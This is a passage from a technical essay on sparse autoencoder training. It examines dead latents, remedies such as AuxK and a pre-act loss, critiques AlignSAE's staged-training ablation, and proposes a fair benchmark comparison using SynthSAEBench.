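$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat{e}\rVert_2^2,$$

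typically with $\alpha = 1/32$. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training. Like k-annealing, AuxK lets more latents learn than the target $k$ allows. However, it reserves the extra places for dead latents and keeps them available throughout training.

If the SAE applies a ReLU before forming $\hat{e}$, as in Simon and colleagues' version, AuxK gives no gradient to latents whose values are negative before the ReLU. In their synthetic experiments, AuxK mainly stopped latents with positive values from falling below zero during training, and it did not make the shared bias learn faster. AuxK helped at moderate $\gamma$, but much less at $\gamma \ge 30$, where most of the dead latents had started with negative values.

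In January 2025, Anthropic described a "pre-act loss" that applies whenever a latent is inactive:

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - h_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert, \qquad \lambda_P = 3\times10^{-6}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the latent's threshold and $h_i$ is its value before the threshold is applied. The published formula instead uses the symbol for the value after the threshold. With that value, an inactive latent's encoder row would receive no gradient, and the name of the loss also suggests the value before the threshold.

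On this reading, each input that leaves the latent inactive moves its encoder row slightly towards that input. For a dead latent, these steps together move the row towards the average activation. The loss can therefore act on latents that an offset has made inactive, which AuxK may not do, although the loss doesn't indicate which feature they should learn.

The weight is tiny because the loss acts on almost every input. Suppose a latent's decoder column has length one. If the latent is active on one input in 1,000, the loss's total upward push on its value is about 0.003 per active input. If it is active on one in 10 million, the total is about 30 per active input. The loss therefore hardly affects ordinary latents but can strongly affect nearly dead ones. Anthropic's sparsity ramp is less selective because it weakens the penalty for every latent.

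### What a dead-latent count leaves out

The published figures come from different models and use different thresholds, so they do not rank the remedies.

| SAE | Main remedies | Inactive for | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2, 2 million latents | none | 10 million tokens | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, 16 million latents | transposed start, AuxK | 10 million tokens | 7% |
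| Transformer Circuits Thread, April 2024 | ramp, transposed start, changed penalty | 10 million samples | under 1% |
| Simon and colleagues, ESM3, layer 24 | none | 100,000 held-out inputs | about 75% |
| Simon and colleagues, ESM3, layer 24 | AuxK | 100,000 held-out inputs | about 25% |
| Simon and colleagues, ESM3, layer 24 | centring | 100,000 held-out inputs | near zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | ramp, transposed start, bias set from data, pre-act loss | not given | not given |

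A latent that is active on one input in 10 million has a 99% chance of counting as dead in a test on 100,000 inputs, a 37% chance in a test on 10 million, and almost no chance over the 102 million vectors that the resampling rule checks. Anthropic's 2023 SAEs had a cluster of latents with roughly this activation rate, and almost none of them were interpretable. In a comment published with that work, Neel Nanda reported a replication with no dead latents, but more than half of its latents were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction.

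Some changes reduce the number of dead latents without improving the dictionary. On ESM3, normalising each input and rescaling it to a standard length cut dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer known biological concepts than one trained without this step. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues could also keep most latents alive by starting them all along one or two principal directions, but a wide dictionary then begins with almost no variety.

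Centring, by contrast, improved the learned features as well as the number of living latents. In synthetic data with known features, the average cosine between a feature and its closest learned direction rose from 0.38 to 0.97. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192 latents. If about three quarters of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the main runs on this layer, the two SAEs had similar numbers of living latents, and the centred SAE's advantage would come from better latents and not just from more of them.

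Combining remedies makes it hard to measure the effect of a schedule. If transposed initialisation and AuxK already keep almost every latent alive, adding a ramp can hardly reduce the number of dead latents, even if it would help an SAE without those remedies. If outliers kill most latents before training, a ramp may appear useless, although it might prevent later deaths once the activations are centred. A fair test of a schedule would therefore include counts of dead latents at the first and last steps.

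## What comparisons of staged and joint training show

A comparison tests staging only if its models are trained with the same losses and differ in when those losses apply. Most of the evidence for AlignSAE does not meet this condition. For example, Yang and colleagues measure how much more information the best slot carries about a concept than the second-best slot, as a fraction of the concept's entropy. AlignSAE scores 0.173, while an SAE trained without labels, only on reconstruction and sparsity, scores 0.000. The difference is evidence for supervision but not for starting it late. One ablation is relevant to the timing because it drops stage one and applies every loss from the first step.

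### AlignSAE without its first stage

The last row of the table is a calculation from the published losses and weights.

| | All losses from the first step | With stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss | 0.0412 | 0.0256 |
| Sparsity loss | 0.2682 | 0.0209 |
| Independence score | 157.80 | 4.76 |
| Diagonal accuracy, held-out questions | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Reported total loss | 3.34 | 1.86 |
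| Sum of the five weighted losses | 1.77 | 1.81 |

Stage one lowered the reconstruction loss by 38% and the next two figures by far more, but binding was slightly better without it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite this ablation for their claim that optimising the full objective from scratch can produce "unstable binding". One run cannot show instability across runs, and binding was good in the one they report. The weighted sum of the binding, orthogonality and value losses was also slightly lower without stage one, at about 1.72 compared with 1.79. If early labels had led training into a bad minimum, one would expect to see it in these losses.

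The accuracy gap of 1.6 points is too small to be evidence for joint training either. There are only twelve unseen phrasings, two for each relation, so 1.6 points would correspond to about a fifth of the questions with a single phrasing. In the main results for layer 6, the staged SAE has an accuracy of 1.000 on test questions and 0.912 on unseen phrasings, both more than four points away from the 0.954 in the table. The reconstruction error in the main results is 0.0742, nearly three times the 0.0256 in the table, whereas removing stage one changed it by a factor of 1.6. If both staged SAEs come from the same recipe and layer, and the measurements are comparable, two runs of one recipe differ by more than the apparent effect of stage one. Yang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated seeds for this comparison.

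### What the independence score can hide

Like the orthogonality penalty, the independence score can be lowered by rescaling, because it grows with the fourth power of the free latents' activations. If all free activations became 2.4 times smaller and the decoder columns 2.4 times longer, the score would fall 33-fold, exactly the reported drop, without changing the reconstruction or any correlation between latents. Yang and colleagues write that the score "explodes" without stage one, but that increase alone doesn't establish their conclusion that the free latents become highly correlated and redundant.

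However, scale alone can't explain the whole table. The sparsity loss, which is the mean activation of the free latents, fell 12.8-fold. Shrinking every activation by that factor would have cut the independence score about 27,000-fold. Something else about the free latents must have changed, possibly the number of live ones.

Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the free latents survives stage one, that the survivors' activations are $c$ times as large as in the joint run, and that the correlations between them are the same. The sparsity loss is then multiplied by $qc$. The independence score runs over pairs of latents, so it is multiplied by $q^2c^4$. Matching the table requires

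$$qc = \frac{1}{12.8}, \qquad q^2c^4 = \frac{1}{33},$$

which gives $c \approx 2.2$ and $q \approx 0.035$. A staged SAE in which more than 96% of the free latents had died would therefore reproduce both figures.

Nearly the same equations hold if every latent stays alive but each is active on about 29 times fewer questions, which would mean that stage one had produced a much sparser code. A count of dead latents and a value for L0 would distinguish this success from the failure, but the ablation reports neither. Its figures therefore don't support the idea that a reconstruction-only stage prevents dead latents.

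### A total that includes an unexplained term

Excluding the independence score, the staged run has a slightly higher loss than the joint run. Its reported total is almost 50% lower because the independence score adds 1.58 to the joint run's total and only 0.05 to the staged run's.

The ablation's meaning depends on whether training minimised the independence score. If it did, the joint run finished with a large loss that it could have avoided, which would be evidence that using all the losses from the start leads to a poor solution. An earlier version of Yang and colleagues' appendix lists independence as a trained loss with a weight of 0.01, to be skipped only when the SAE has more than 10,000 free latents. The SAE for one-step questions has exactly 10,000, so under that rule the loss would apply to it.

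On the other hand, the joint run could have reduced the term from 1.58 to 0.10 by halving the free activations and doubling the decoder columns, without affecting the reconstruction. It did not do so in about 94,000 steps, which suggests that training only logged the score and did not use its gradient.

### Unequal training

Yang and colleagues don't mention extending stage two for the joint run, which skips stage one. The staged SAE therefore probably trained for 600 epochs and the joint SAE for 500. That 20% of extra training, about 19,000 steps, could explain some of the staged SAE's advantage in reconstruction.

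The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Yang and colleagues hold it constant at 0.001, with no warm-up or final decay, arguing that the two stages already provide a curriculum. The joint run has no such curriculum, so it takes full-size steps on all five losses from random weights. A short learning-rate warm-up might have helped the joint run as much as stage one helped the staged run. Yang and colleagues also keep the default loss weights instead of tuning them. This avoids deliberately favouring either run, but the best weights may differ between joint and staged training.

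The ablation's most serious omission is swap success, the measurement that staging is most likely to worsen. Diagonal accuracy would not reveal a slot that detects a relation without controlling the answer, as in the birth-city example.

### Whether the route to the final L0 matters

Other comparisons isolate the schedule better but measure different things. The paired runs on Llama 3.1 8B, with fixed and annealed $k$, measured reconstruction and the number of latents in use. The experiments on ImageNet embeddings also measured retrieval quality. Testing whether a schedule changes which features the latents represent requires data with known features.

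*Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses a toy model to compare SAEs trained with a rising, falling or constant L0. The results suggest that the way L0 changes during training can damage the dictionary, but that starting with a high L0 gives no advantage over starting at the correct value of 11.

Runs with L0 fixed at the wrong value help explain the asymmetry. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correct latents, whereas at an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 falls from 20 therefore probably reaches the final setting with much of its dictionary already correct, while one whose L0 rises from 2 probably has to relearn almost everything.

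The rising SAE also had only the last 5,000 steps for this, so it may have been slow rather than permanently stuck. Holding L0 at 11 for another 25,000 steps would test Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suggestion that it was in a local minimum. The falling schedule is also mild compared with those in use. It reduces L0 by a factor of less than 2, while the schedule for Llama 3.1 8B reduces $k$ by a factor of about 80. Reconstruction constrains the directions much less at such a high starting value, and the toy model does not show whether the latents would still be mostly right.

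How this applies to a penalty ramp is less obvious. A ReLU SAE with zero biases starts with about half of its latents active, so its L0 falls to its final value with or without a ramp. But a full penalty from the start suppresses latents with inaccurate directions the most, so L0 might drop below its final value early on and rise again as the directions improve. The SAE would then spend part of its training in the range where mixed latents reconstruct better than correct ones. A ramp would make such a dip less likely. Plotting L0 against training steps for both schedules would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

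No training schedule helps if the final L0 is too low. The SAE then merges features that occur together, and it also mixes into each latent negative components of features that tend not to occur with the latent's main feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. They think such exclusions are common in language, so this mixing could affect most of a dictionary.

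### Why reconstruction is a poor judge of schedules

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, with lower error counted as better. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, an SAE built from the true features had higher error than one that mixed features at every L0 below the true value. A training schedule that preserved the right features at a low L0 would therefore look worse on this plot than one that mixed them.

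This weakens the most favourable result for AlignSAE's first stage. Its lower reconstruction loss may come from better latents or from a more efficient mixture, and the published figures fit either explanation.

For real language models, where no one knows the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure of mixing that needs only the decoder. It is the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder columns,

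$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big| .$$

If many latents partly contain the same few features, their decoder columns point in more similar directions and $c_{dec}$ rises. In the toy model, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 across five seeds. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 that the method selects coincided with the L0 that gave the best results at detecting known concepts from a few latents.

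Two schedules that finish with the same L0 could be compared on $c_{dec}$, but dead latents would distort the result. A latent that died early keeps a nearly random decoder column, and random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular. A dictionary with many dead latents could therefore score well, so the average should exclude them.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test with known features. Each activation has 768 dimensions and is a sum of the directions of its active features, on average 34 out of 16,384. Some features are active far more often than others. Many belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and there are weak random correlations between features across the hierarchy. The standard SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for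 language models presumably also have fewer latents than there are features to learn.

The main experiments use five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45, and 200 million samples per SAE. One measure matches latents to features one to one and averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. Another treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates the F1 score. The best SAE of any type reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for linear classifiers trained on the labels, so a better schedule could still produce a measurable improvement.

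The benchmark does not yet test schedules, because they vary together with the type of SAE.

| SAE | Sparsity schedule | Control of L0 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | $\lambda$ ramps up over the first third | controller after the ramp | no problem |
| JumpReLU | starting weight of 1.0, no ramp | controller from the first step | few |
| BatchTopK | fixed $k$ | set by $k$ | more at an L0 of 15, despite AuxK |

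Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the L1 SAEs had no trouble with dead latents as long as the penalty was ramped. This implies that the ramp matters, but they give no figures for L1 SAEs without one. Their ramp lasts about 65,000 steps, more than six times as many as Anthropic's in 2024, so even a clear benefit would not show that a short ramp is enough.

The JumpReLU runs are weaker evidence that a ramp is unnecessary than they seem, because their high initial thresholds impose much of the sparsity before the penalty has any effect. The thresholds start at 1.0, the latents start at length 0.5, and the activations have an average length of 28. If the encoder rows also have length 0.5, the value of a random latent has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it exceeds the threshold on only about 2% of inputs. The SAE would then start with roughly 100 of its 4,096 latents active, not far above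 its final L0. With the original JumpReLU threshold of 0.001, about half would be active.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ also changes during these runs. A controller compares a running average of L0 with the target and multiplies $\lambda$ by a factor slightly above or below 1. The change is at most 0.03% per step, and a hundred times smaller while L0 is already moving towards the target. At the maximum rate, $\lambda$ doubles in about 2,300 of the 195,000 steps, and it can end as much as 100 times larger or smaller than it started. If L0 stays too high at first, the controller itself ramps $\lambda$ up.

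In a version of the benchmark with a deeper hierarchy, the ramped L1 SAE did poorly on every measure, while JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in the middle. This isn't evidence against ramps, because the L1 penalty also shrinks activations, a bias that JumpReLU and BatchTopK avoid. Isolating the ramp's effect would require a comparison with an L1 SAE trained without one.

An L0 of 15 is a good setting for testing k-annealing in BatchTopK SAEs, because the number of dead latents rose there even though the SAEs used AuxK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to register in the dead-latent window, and they suspect that poor local minima are the cause. The problem was worse in Matryoshka SAEs, which also require the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input by themselves. Giving each of these groups its own auxiliary loss reduced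 dead latents and improved the match to the true features. Since a better auxiliary loss helped, annealing might help too.

All features in the synthetic benchmark are single directions, which may not be true of language models, and no one knows how strong the correlations or how deep the hierarchy should be. The benchmark also lacks the large activation outliers that, in AlphaFold3, left most latents dead before training began, so a schedule that works on the benchmark could still fail on badly centred activations.

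### The design of a fair comparison

The benchmark nevertheless makes a proper test of staging feasible. Each delayed loss needs to be tested separately, because a result for a sparsity ramp is not evidence about late supervision.

| What changes | Without staging | With staging | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | constant $\lambda$ | ramps over 5%, 33% and 100% of training; a hard switch | dead latents and match to true features |
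| Number of active latents | fixed $k$ | $k$ falling from a higher value; $k$ rising from a lower one | dead latents and match to true features |
| Binding loss | full weight from the first step | a hard switch; a ramp | slot accuracy and direction of the slot's decoder column |
| Orthogonality penalty | full weight from the first step | a hard switch, with the binding loss always on | correlation between slots and free latents |

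The last two rows can share their unstaged arm, so the table contains twelve arms. One SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on an Nvidia H100. Training five seeds per arm would take 15 to 20 hours at one L0, plus time for trial runs to set the loss weights.

The benchmark records which features are active, and these records supply the labels. Its hierarchy also contains groups of features that never occur together, which suits a binding loss that picks one correct slot per input. The true feature directions are known, so comparing decoder columns with them can replace the swap test. A slot's decoder column should point along the true feature if the slot reconstructs its concept, but will be short or point elsewhere if the slot only detects the concept while a free latent reconstructs it.

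Staged and joint runs should use the same data, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. If supervision starts after epoch 100, a 600-epoch staged run trains under the full objective for only 500 epochs, so it should be compared with two joint runs, one of 600 epochs and one of 500. If the staged SAE beats only the 500-epoch run, its extra training is enough to explain the difference.

The arms should also have the same final L0, and the comparison should cover several values around the true L0. It is better to search for the final $\lambda$ that gives each arm the desired L0 than to use a controller that adjusts $\lambda$ throughout training, because the controller would alter the schedules being compared.

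A hard switch needs one more precaution, because it disturbs the optimiser. Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes, which with the usual settings takes about 1,000 steps to catch up with a change. If the new losses bring much larger gradients that point consistently in one direction, then $t$ steps after the switch the step size, relative to the learning rate, is about

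$$\frac{1 - 0.9^t}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}},$$

which peaks at 6.6 after 12 steps. Steps of that size could turn off latents that stage one had trained, and the optimiser would be responsible, not the order of the losses. AlignSAE uses these settings without gradient clipping. A brief learning-rate warm-up after the switch removes the effect, and the joint arm should then have the same warm-up at the same step.

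With five independent seeds per arm, a difference in means has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level, so five seeds may not be enough to detect small effects. Using the same initial weights and data order in both arms can reduce this noise. Language-model benchmarks are even noisier. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark partly because SAEBench scores vary too much between runs to detect small improvements without many seeds.

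Dead-latent counts need the same threshold in every arm and should be taken at the first step, the end of each stage and the last step. It also makes sense to run the L1 arms first without AuxK or resampling, because either could hide an effect of the ramp, and then with them, because that is how people train SAEs in practice.

A smaller test on GPT-2 would train four versions of AlignSAE, with and without stage one and with and without the orthogonality penalty, for 600 epochs each and score them on swaps. If free latents learn to encode the concepts during stage one, removing the penalty should do less damage in joint training, where the remaining losses all start together, than it did in the staged version. If swaps fail just as badly in joint training without the penalty, the schedule did not cause the leakage. If joint training fails at swaps even with the penalty, that would be the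 first direct evidence that the slots need a reconstruction-only stage.
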